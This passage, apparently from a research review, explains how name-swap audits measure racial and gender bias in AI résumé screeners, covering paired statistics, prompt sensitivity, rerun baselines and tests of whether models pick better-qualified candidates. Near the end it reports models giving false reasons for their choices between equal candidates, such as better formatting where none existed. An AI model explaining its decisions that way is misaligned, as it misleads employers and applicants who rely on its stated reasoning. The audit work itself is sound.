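| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 8.1% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 11.7% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 9.2% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 6.9% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 5.6% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 7.4% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
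| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 2.3% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 5.9% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably a slip for October 2025. The model belongs to the later group either way.)

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models at once. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also favoured Black names, but their gaps did not remain significant after the correction. The other four models' gaps could easily be zero.

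The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, and nine of those gaps remained statistically significant after the correction. The other two models, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap.

### How the paired statistics work

When both candidates in a pair get a yes, or both get a no, the pair contributes nothing to the gap. Only *discordant pairs*, in which the answers differ, affect it. GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,396 of them. In 953 the white name got the yes and the Black name the no, and in 443 it was the other way round. The gap is therefore

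(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no systematic difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 should have favoured the white name. *McNemar's test* measures how far the counts are from an even split. With b for the pairs that favour one group and c for the pairs that favour the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c).

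The 1 makes a small correction for using whole counts. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the statistic is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. GPT-5.4-mini had 871 pairs that favoured the white name and 904 that favoured the Black one. Its statistic is 32² ÷ 1,775, or about 0.6, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

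McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each advert was used in four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole adverts, and their conclusions did not change.

Pairing makes the estimates much more precise. GPT-4o-mini advanced 48% of candidates, so if Gao and colleagues had given it two unrelated sets of 24,024 candidates, the standard error of the racial gap would have been about 0.46 percentage points. With pairs, it is about 0.13. Matching that precision without pairs would have taken about 13 times as many candidates.

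### How large the gaps are

Gao and colleagues compare the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo with the lower, 1.6-point figure from the 2022 field experiment, but the model's gap is almost exactly the same as the experiment's average of 2.1 points. But employers contacted about a quarter of the applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91%, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the employers. The model rejected résumés with Black names roughly a quarter more often than those with white names.

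All 14 models would pass the four-fifths rule for race. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, has an impact ratio of about 0.93 for white names. Only Claude 3 Haiku would fail the rule for gender. It selected only 25% of candidates and favoured women by 5.80 percentage points, which implies selection rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women and an impact ratio of 0.79. Gao and colleagues did not calculate impact ratios. Their paper emphasises race, so readers could easily overlook that its largest gap by far is between men and women.

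Names can affect individual applicants even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 7.4% of pairs, but it favoured the Black name about as often as the white one, so the differences cancelled out. Some of these reversals may have come from particular names, and others from randomness that remained at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues treat the answers as fully repeatable and don't report how often the model gave two different answers for the same candidate with the same name. Without that figure, we can't tell how many of the 1,775 reversals the name caused. The average gap is more reliable, since random reversals should affect both groups equally.

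The results for GPT-oss-120b deserve less weight than the others. It answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the researchers built the candidates for both in the same way. The paper does not explain the difference. Each gap is still measured between comparable candidates within one test, but something other than the names probably changed between the two tests.

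### What the test leaves out

The adverts in this experiment gave only the company, job title, place and date. They listed no duties or requirements, so the model had little to compare a candidate's experience with. A name may matter more when the model has so little other information. A long list of requirements might also give a model more ways to mark one group down. The experiment cannot test either possibility, because every advert had the same four fields.

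One-word answers hide small effects. As with an employer's cut-off, a slight preference changes the answer only for candidates near the point where the model switches from no to yes. Each model sets that point itself, and the share of yes answers under the same prompt ranged from 13% to 91% across models. An employer that takes the 50 highest scores would need to know how names change the score, which yes-or-no answers don't show.

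Gao and colleagues also turned off the GPT-5 family's reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer. Many of the models they tested are small, cheap versions. Employers with thousands of applications might well choose these, but the results may not apply to the largest models. The researchers wrote their own prompt and did not test any commercial screening product. Other researchers have found that the wording of the prompt and the choice of identity cue can change the measured gap.

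Any test that changes only names can also miss bias based on other signs of race or sex. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from their real applications, the impact ratios barely changed. Models could still often infer an applicant's race and sex from the remaining text. A screener that deletes names before scoring would pass a name test perfectly, even if it marked people down for other signs of the same traits.

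### Did newer training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that *post-training* caused the reversal. This is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful or offensive answers. They think GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the bias in its original training text, and that later post-training first pushed models towards favouring Black and female candidates and has since brought some of them close to neutral. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the Texas study, also suggests that post-training may explain the models' slight preference for women and non-white candidates.

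The idea is plausible, because models from eight providers lean the same way or show no gap, and developers do try to remove prejudice against minorities in post-training. Wilson and Caliskan's main result gives the idea little support, because it reversed when the names were equally common. The result does fit the idea, since embedding models learn to place related texts close together and usually get little of the training that makes a chatbot inoffensive.

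Gao and colleagues' evidence for a change over time is weaker than their paper's headline suggests, because their "before" group contains only one model. Gaebler and colleagues tested several other models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found in them the pattern that Gao and colleagues associate with models from 2024 and later.

The two studies disagree about GPT-3.5, which rated women and minority candidates higher in the Texas study but favoured men and white candidates in Gao and colleagues' study. An and colleagues found a third pattern in GPT, which favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Gaebler and colleagues repeated their test with résumés alone, and again without asking for a written summary first. The direction of the bias stayed the same, so neither feature explains the different results. The disagreement might come from differences in the type of job, in whether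 the model gave a rating or a yes-or-no answer, or in the version of GPT-3.5. If the direction of one model's bias depends on these details, a single task cannot show that a whole generation of models was biased against Black applicants.

Gao and colleagues also argue that the race and gender gaps suggest a common cause, because models that favour white names tend to favour men too. This apparent link depends on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but slightly below zero without that model. Among the others, Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women but showed no clear racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap.

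Differences within one company's models are also hard to attribute to post-training alone. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B four months apart. The smaller model favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger one showed almost no gap. The models differ in size as well as training, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that size may matter.

A direct test of the explanation would compare the same model before and after post-training. Some developers of open-weight models publish both versions. The earlier version may not follow the instruction to answer in one word, but a researcher can still measure the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If the preference for Black names appeared only after post-training, the evidence for the explanation would be much stronger. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Gaebler and colleagues ran this comparison.

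In the 14-model study, no model released since 2024 was biased against Black names on this task, and many had a small bias in the other direction. An employer that assumes a model will repeat human recruiters' prejudices could easily look for the wrong problem. Lowering an applicant's chances because of a white or male name is disparate treatment, just as it is with a Black or female name.

### Newer models

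Two studies from later in 2026 tested models that Gao and colleagues did not. Vohra and Ravikiran used five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each of 12 hiring profiles 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes.

The models shortlisted the candidate in 56% of their decisions. The rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval excludes an average gap of more than about half a point in either direction. An interval this narrow with so few profiles suggests that the name hardly ever changed the decision, possibly because the profiles varied widely in quality, so few were borderline.

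The same models rated Black names slightly higher, by 0.047 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the rating test on two models with reasoning turned on, the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The rerun was small and both figures are very uncertain, but the drop is some reason to think that tests without reasoning overstate the effect.

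In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models score résumés from 0 to 100. They used 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian Americans, and compared every pair of groups defined by ethnicity and sex. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant differences, while Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. At those scores, a cut-off of 80 would reject the Hispanic men and advance the South Asian women.

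Roy and colleagues also compared surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups protected by India's constitution, with other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference overall, but some individual scores were far apart. When they removed two required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under Pooja Nadar, the name from the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Both had scored 85 on the full résumé. In another case, the name from the protected group scored 23 points higher. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and random variation could account for some of them, but a test that finds no bias against a group can still miss a large gap in one applicant's score.

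Neither paper gives release dates, so it is unclear which of these nine models came out in the second half of 2026. No published name test seems to cover the models released in the last months of the year. Two of the nine, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-OSS-120B, were already in Gao and colleagues' panel. GPT-OSS-120B showed no clear racial gap in either study. Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by about one point in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions. Its ratings in Vohra and Ravikiran's test also favoured Black names, but the difference could be due to chance.

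## How prompts, identity cues and outputs change the measured bias

In the phone-screen test by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B advanced slightly more women than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to predict applicants' salaries, and it gave men higher figures than women with the same work history. Both results can be right because the two teams changed different things on the résumé and asked for different outputs, and either choice can shrink, widen or reverse a measured gap.

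### One résumé, three outputs

Keita and colleagues started with 2,484 anonymised public résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for each sex in six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white). Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in name, honorific (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.), pronouns, and a clause about memberships and languages. They also described men with words such as "decisive" and "analytical" and women with words such as "empathetic" and "supportive". The membership clause was the same for men and women of the same group, so it cannot explain a difference between the sexes.

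Five models processed every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. All belong to model families from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so the numbers may not hold for current models. The prompt assigned the model the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior human-resources expert with fairness training. For each version, the model predicted a salary, suggested ten job titles and wrote a short recommendation.

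Men's versions got the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The job titles differed less. A managerial title came first on the list more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The recommendations used more words suggesting warmth for women and more suggesting assertiveness for men.

Much of the difference in the recommendations came from models repeating words that the researchers had put into the résumés. To measure how much, Keita and colleagues deleted both the men's and the women's inserted words from both recommendations in each pair. Deleting only the words inserted into each candidate's own résumé would have created a false gap. For example, "strong" appeared only in men's résumés, so if a model called everyone strong, the word would have been deleted from men's recommendations but not from women's. After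 the deletion, the warmth gap in the recruiter role fell from 1.0–2.3 points to 0–1.3 points.

The salary result also needs careful interpretation because the prompt asked the model to "predict the candidate's annual salary". Women earn less than comparable men, so an accurate model would predict lower salaries for them. An employer that based its offers on those predictions would still pay women less. But predicting pay is a different task from choosing whom to interview, and a model can favour men in the first task and women in the second.

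### Separating the name from the adjectives

The salary gap reflects the combined effect of all the cues, and some of them could be relevant to the job. The men's leadership phrases included "board committee chair" and "senior manager", while the women's included "people manager" and "team lead". A model that predicts higher pay for a board committee chair than for a team lead may be responding to the position rather than the applicant's sex.

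Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 300 of the résumés, in Black and white versions, and the four models still available. They separated the *identity header* (the name, honorific and pronouns) from the descriptive wording, and made all four combinations of the two. Let S(M, f) be the predicted salary for a résumé with a male header and female-coded wording, and so on for the other three. The two effects are then

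header effect = ½ [S(M, m) − S(F, m) + S(M, f) − S(F, f)]

wording effect = ½ [S(M, m) − S(M, f) + S(F, m) − S(F, f)]

When we add the effects of the header and the wording, the two mixed versions cancel out and leave S(M, m) − S(F, f), the gap between the original male and female versions. The two effects therefore account for the whole gap. The table gives the results for the recruiter role, as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions.

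| Model | Male header | Male-coded wording | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral 7B | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The wording accounted for the gap in GPT-4o-mini, while the header accounted for a third to three fifths of it in the other three models. When the prompt described the senior expert, the header had a clear effect only in Llama, but male-coded wording raised the salary in all four models.

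A test of GPT-4o-mini would have found a gap favouring men if it changed everything, but no clear bias if it changed only the header. Whether the wording effect counts as sex bias depends on how real applicants write. If women describe themselves as supportive more often than men do, the word is a proxy for sex, and penalising it could cause adverse impact. Keita and colleagues took their phrases from lists written by a language model and did not check whether people associate the phrases with men or women. The size of the effect on real applicants is therefore unknown.

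Some cues signal identity much more clearly than others. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each résumé version represented, the models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. For white versions they did so only 8% of the time, and usually answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and white versions was therefore closer to comparing a résumé that signals race with one that doesn't.

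The most direct way to signal a trait is to state it. One prompt in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives the candidate's gender or race, adds that no other background is available, and asks the model to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to this person. The ratings can show which jobs the model associates with a group, but not how much gender or race would affect its rating of a résumé that lists ten years of payroll experience.

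### Comparing a name swap with a rerun

In a small experiment by Keita and colleagues, changing the sex on a résumé altered the job titles GPT-4o-mini suggested no more than sending the same prompt twice did. The experiment used eight résumés and measured the overlap between lists of titles, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no title in common. Two answers to the same prompt had an overlap of 0.52, and the lists for men and women had an overlap of 0.53. Without this comparison, a reader could easily mistake another of their results for strong evidence that sex changes the advice. With GPT-4o-mini in the recruiter role, the top five titles for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap of only 0.37.

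A *rerun baseline* measures how much the output changes when the input stays the same. For yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can run each résumé twice under each of two names and compare two rates. The swap rate is how often the two names get different answers. The rerun rate is how often the same name gets different answers on its two runs, averaged over both names.

Suppose a résumé has a chance p of a yes under one name and q under the other, and each run is independent. The two names then get different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs under the first name differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two under the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of those two is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and subtracting it from the swap rate gives

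p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

Across many résumés, the swap rate minus the rerun rate equals the average squared effect of the name on an applicant's chances. If names had no effect, this difference would be zero, however much the model's decisions varied between runs.

Suppose the two names get different answers in 80 of 1,000 pairs, and reruns differ 6% of the time. The difference between the rates is 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. Its square root is about 0.14, so the name typically changes an applicant's chance of a yes by about 14 percentage points. If each name gets the yes in 40 of the 80 pairs, the average gap is zero, and the name helps some applicants as much as it hurts others. If one name gets the yes in 70 pairs and the other in 10, the first has an average advantage of 6 percentage points.

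*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *directional bias*, a consistent advantage for one group, from *symmetric instability*, in which changing the name changes the evaluation but no group comes out ahead on average. With symmetric instability, the impact ratio can be exactly 1, in which case an audit of selection rates would not detect the problem.

In one study, four models wrote 982,656 summaries of synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and each model summarised every version twice. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that judged how well the applicant suited the job. The average tone of the summaries barely changed with the name, and the factual sentences remained largely accurate. Changing the name mainly caused occasional large changes in the fourth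 sentence.

One of their measures scored how strongly that sentence presented the applicant as someone who takes initiative. For each model, the researchers found the size of change in this score that only 5% of reruns exceeded, then counted how often name swaps exceeded it. With GPT-4o-mini, name swaps exceeded that size at most 1.06 times as often as reruns. With Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, replacing an Asian man's name with a white woman's produced a change above that size in nearly 10% of cases, about twice the rerun rate. These large changes split almost evenly, 4.6% in one direction and 5.0% in the other.

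Nghiem and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma act as hiring managers and score each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés themselves, Black and Hispanic women got the highest averages and white men the lowest, with a gap of 0.17 points. When it saw only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summaries, the group averages were within 0.04 points of each other. But the same applicant's scores under the eight names differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% for the résumés.

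For the whole summary, which recruiters would normally see, disagreement was 5.9%, almost the same as for the résumés. The rates for Gemma's scores were also close, at 8.3% for whole summaries and 8.1% for résumés. Nghiem and colleagues did not subtract a rerun baseline, so these figures include some disagreement that would have occurred without any change of name.

They also found that between 72% and 88% of the cases that changed a lot after a name swap also changed a lot on a rerun. They suggest that employers use reruns to find these unstable cases and send them to a person, which requires no information about race or sex. Reruns would probably catch fewer cases in practice, because the researchers counted a case as unstable if a rerun under any of the eight names produced a large change, and an employer has only one name to rerun.

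### Edits that have nothing to do with identity

A rerun baseline can also be too low. Nghiem and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so many reruns produced nearly the same text. Gemma's initiative score was identical in 77% of reruns. Even an edit unrelated to race or sex might change the output more than a rerun does.

Nghiem and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation: swaps between names of the same race usually caused fewer large changes than swaps across races. But they gave the men and women of each racial group the same surname, so only swaps across races changed the surname as well as the first name. The larger edit alone could account for some of the difference.

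A better control is to replace a name with another from the same group. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with four embedding models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advert. They replaced one white woman's name with another that was about as common, and did the same for the other groups. They measured *exclusion*, the share of top-ranked résumés that fall out of the top group after an edit. If two of the top five drop out, exclusion is 40%.

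Swapping names across race or sex removed about 46% of the top five résumés on average. Swaps within the same group had a very similar effect. An auditor who tested only swaps between groups could have mistaken the models' sensitivity to any new name for discrimination.

Seshadri and colleagues also edited résumés without changing the names, either by replacing ten random characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, to imitate typing errors, or by replacing line breaks with spaces. Removing the line breaks pushed 73% of the top five résumés out of the top five in Mistral's embedding model. The average across all models and list lengths was 28% for résumés written by a language model and 15% for résumés collected from the web. A parser could easily remove the same line breaks from the payroll clerk's PDF, so the clerk's ranking could depend on layout, which no employer would have chosen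 as a criterion.

In Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the top five résumés, while the opposite change removed only 28%. Sensitivity to small edits does not fully explain this gap, because it alone should produce about equal figures. The other three models were instead more likely to drop a résumé when a woman's name became a man's.

### Instructions, adverts and order

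The instruction can change the salary gap even when the résumé stays the same. Keita and colleagues asked for each salary three times, always including the full résumé, and told the model to base its answer on the name only, the name and pronouns, or the entire profile. The gap was larger with the name-only instruction than with the entire-profile one in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. For Mistral in the recruiter role, it was $4,846 with the name-only instruction and $2,088 with the entire-profile one. The instruction probably encouraged the model to use the name, so Keita and colleagues treat these results as a stress test, not as typical use.

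Describing the model as a senior expert with fairness training did not reliably narrow the salary gap. Compared with the recruiter role, it significantly narrowed the gap in seven of 15 comparisons and widened it in two. With the entire-profile instruction, the gap changed significantly only for GPT-3.5. The two roles also differed in experience and working method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of mentioning fairness training.

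Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, found that every model they tested was sensitive to how they wrote the prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in Japan, suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job advert. Karvonen and Marks found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that realistic company details can also affect bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that measuring a model's bias requires several kinds of question.

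A test with 100,000 résumés and one prompt can measure the gap between groups very precisely for that prompt, but its margin of error covers only the choice of résumés. Adding more résumés does not show how much the gap depends on the prompt's wording. To learn that, an auditor has to write several reasonable prompts and compare the results. An audit of one employer's screener needs to test the prompt that employer uses.

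Rozado (2026) found that when a model compares candidates directly, their order in the prompt can also affect which one it selects. If a model picks the first candidate 60% of the time regardless of sex, and women always come first, it will appear to favour women by 20 percentage points. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* pairs a man's CV with a woman's in each comparison, then swaps the genders so that a better CV cannot give either sex an advantage. Balancing gender and order takes four prompts for every pair of CVs.

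### Checking that the test could have found bias

An audit may find no difference between names because the model ignores them, but it would also find none if the model gave every applicant 7 out of 10 or only counted keywords. A *positive control* is a known difference that a working test should detect.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint from July, audited three current models. The researchers first confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality. They then tried to provoke bias by making the candidates weaker, using a more casual prompt and adding employers' language about "culture fit". The effects of race and gender were very small and stayed small under all these conditions. This is stronger evidence than a single null result because the models clearly responded to the résumés' content and the researchers tested conditions where bias seemed most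 likely.

The models consistently preferred candidates who appeared more experienced. Most of this preference, which could be mistaken for age bias, came from how the researchers had built the résumés, but a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. The one open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

A control based on quality shows that a model reads the résumé, but not that the test could detect a small effect of a name, because the difference between a strong and a weak candidate may be many times larger. To check this, an auditor can plant a bias of known size, for example by subtracting two points from every score given under a Black name, then apply the cut-off again and see whether her analysis finds the change. If almost no decisions change, the candidates are probably too far from the cut-off for the test to be useful.

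A model with a known bias can serve the same purpose. The racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo shows that Gao and colleagues' design can detect a bias of about two points, at least in that model. This makes their near-zero results for some later models more convincing.

### What an audit report needs to state

At a minimum, readers need the following to interpret a measured gap:

- The model's exact version, the test dates, the settings and the full prompt, and whether an employer actually uses that prompt.
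- Everything that differs between the paired résumés, with one complete pair as an example.
- The output and, if the audit turns scores into decisions, the cut-off and each group's selection rate.
- The number of résumés and job adverts, and the gap with its direction and margin of error.
- How often the result changes after a swap between groups, a swap within a group, and a rerun with no change.
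- The range of gaps across different prompts and, where candidates compete directly, across both orders.
- The result of a positive control, and the smallest bias the test could reliably have detected.

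## Testing whether the model prefers the better-qualified applicant

A screener that decided every application by coin toss would reject about half of the best applicants, yet it would pass any test that compares names. Its impact ratio would be close to 1 because it would advance about half of each group. It would also pass the comparison between name swaps and reruns, because the outcome would change equally often in both.

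To test whether a model prefers the better-qualified applicant, an auditor must already know which applicant that is. Hiring records rarely show this, because recruiters' ratings and past hiring decisions may be wrong or biased, and nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Researchers have therefore constructed résumés that make clear which applicant is better qualified.

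### Neutral scores from a poor judge

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested 13 models for competence as well as bias. The models came from the free versions of eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, some of which offered both a fast and a slow model. Webster wrote three fictitious résumés: a strong one for a finance director's job, a reasonable one for a human-resources manager's job and a weak one for a senior job in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters ranked them in that order. Each model then scored every résumé from 1 to 100, under 18 names and with the name removed.

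Grok 3 looked the most neutral. It gave the finance résumé the same average score whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, or was missing, and did the same with the human-resources résumé.

To test competence, Webster also submitted each nameless résumé for the other two jobs. For the human-resources job, GPT-4o gave the human-resources résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all nine combinations of résumé and job, whether the résumé matched the job explained about 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none of the variation in Grok's.

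Two more résumés for the finance job described an imaginary service worker with no finance experience. One was well written. The other was full of financial terms used in meaningless ways, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the well-written résumé 15 and the other 92, while Mistral's Magistral gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both résumés low scores.

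Webster calls a result like Grok's an "illusion of neutrality", in which a model appears fair because it barely evaluates anyone. Grok did reject the well-written service résumé, so it was not scoring at random. It seems to have responded mainly to business vocabulary, which names don't contain. A model that evaluates résumés more competently is not necessarily neutral either. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the stuffed résumé, but it scored the weak fraud résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, depending on the group.

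Tests like these catch only gross failures. Recruiters rarely have to choose between a finance manager and a waiter, and a model that can tell them apart may still rank two finance managers poorly.

### Building pairs with a known better candidate

Castleman and colleagues designed a harder test. For each job, they divide everything a résumé can contain into relevant attributes, such as the skills and degrees in the advert, and irrelevant ones, such as names and unrelated hobbies. With R(c) for the relevant attributes of candidate c, they use two rules:

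c is better than d if R(c) ⊃ R(d)

c and d are equal if R(c) = R(d)

The symbol ⊃ means that c has every relevant qualification that d has, and at least one more. The rules don't determine which candidate is better when each has something the other lacks, such as when one has a payroll certificate and the other has two more years of experience. The researchers therefore don't have to decide how much each qualification is worth, but the test leaves out many of the choices that recruiters find difficult.

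The researchers collected 186 job adverts in 25 categories from the hiring platform Greenhouse. A language model sorted each advert's qualifications into required and preferred ones, then wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. Removing k required qualifications at random produced a weaker candidate, and adding k preferred ones produced a stronger one, with k set to 1, 2 or 3. For example, if the payroll job required experience with tax filings, a weaker résumé with k = 1 might omit only that experience.

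Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of résumés, in case models favour their own writing. Auditors can repeat the procedure with new adverts to produce résumés that a model cannot have seen in training.

To create the equally qualified pairs, the researchers reworded a base résumé without changing its qualifications. They then added signals that, for example, one candidate was a Black woman and the other a white man. Some pairs differed only in names, and others differed in awards or memberships that explicitly stated the candidate's group.

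The model could pick either candidate or abstain. Two measures summarise its choices:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model abstains ÷ all equal pairs

A model could score perfectly on either measure without reading the résumés well. For example, a model that always abstained would have a discriminant validity of 100% and a criterion validity of zero, so an auditor needs both measures.

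### How often models chose the better candidate

The table gives criterion validity for the nine models that Castleman and colleagues tested. The lower figure in each range is for résumés written by Claude and the higher one is for résumés written by Gemini. The last column gives the share of each model's errors that were abstentions. In the rest, the model picked the weaker candidate.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Errors that were abstentions |
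|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 93% |
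| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 94% |

When the candidates differed by one qualification (k = 1), Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 50% to 59%. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were abstentions, whereas random guessing would have picked the weaker candidate half the time. If abstentions also made up 93% of its errors at k = 1, as in the last column, GPT-4o-mini picked the weaker candidate in only about 3% of these pairs and was right about 94% of the time when it made a choice. On the same assumption, Llama 3.1 8B was right in only about three quarters of its choices, although its criterion validity was higher than GPT-4o-mini's. An employer that sends undecided cases to a recruiter would be better off with GPT-4o-mini than with Llama.

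Some of the abstentions may not be errors. In one pair, the advert asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. Since the candidate without a degree might have qualified through experience, abstaining was defensible. In another pair, the better candidate's only advantage was a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models treated the two as equal, as many recruiters would.

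People do not always agree with such an answer key either. Roy and colleagues used the same method to build résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked specialists in the relevant fields to compare the original and edited versions. The specialists agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgements, even though the form highlighted the edits. Without a human score on Castleman and colleagues' own pairs, it is hard to say how much worse the weaker models are than a good recruiter.

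Average criterion validity was 9 percentage points lower on real résumés than on synthetic ones. Castleman and colleagues took ten résumés that software engineers had posted anonymously on Reddit, added any missing required qualifications, and then made stronger and weaker versions. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 97% to 92%, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 72% to 43%, abstaining on all the other pairs. Real résumés contain a lot that is irrelevant to the advert, which probably makes one missing skill harder to notice. Results were also 6 points lower on average for synthetic nurse practitioner résumés than for synthetic software engineer résumés.

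The wording of the prompt affected how readily a model abstained. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 12B had a criterion validity of 96% and a discriminant validity of 37% for software engineering jobs, so it rarely missed the better candidate but often chose between equally qualified ones. When a researcher rephrased the prompt by hand, the figures became 69% and 89%. The average change across the nine models was much smaller, but it may not reflect what happens for an employer that uses one model and one prompt.

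### Choosing between equals

For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 99% of equal pairs and GPT-5 on 98%, but Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 18%. Models generally abstained less when an award or membership stated the candidate's group than when only a name suggested it. They sometimes gave false reasons for their choices, such as better formatting when the two résumés were formatted alike.

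When a résumé showed the candidate's group through awards or memberships, models picked a white man over an equally qualified candidate in 14% of cases and picked members of the other three groups in 22% to 25%. With names alone, the rates were almost equal, at 10% for white men and 11% or 12% for the others. The wording of the awards may partly explain the larger gap, because the researchers inserted each group's name into titles such as "National Association of … Professionals", and most readers would find an award of that kind for white men odd.

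Many deployed systems do not let the model abstain, so Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with forced choices, in which an unbiased model should pick each group about half the time. The models selected white men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored some groups over others, despite having the best criterion validity. A model can be good at spotting a missing qualification and still use race or sex to choose between equally qualified applicants. For a sales job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

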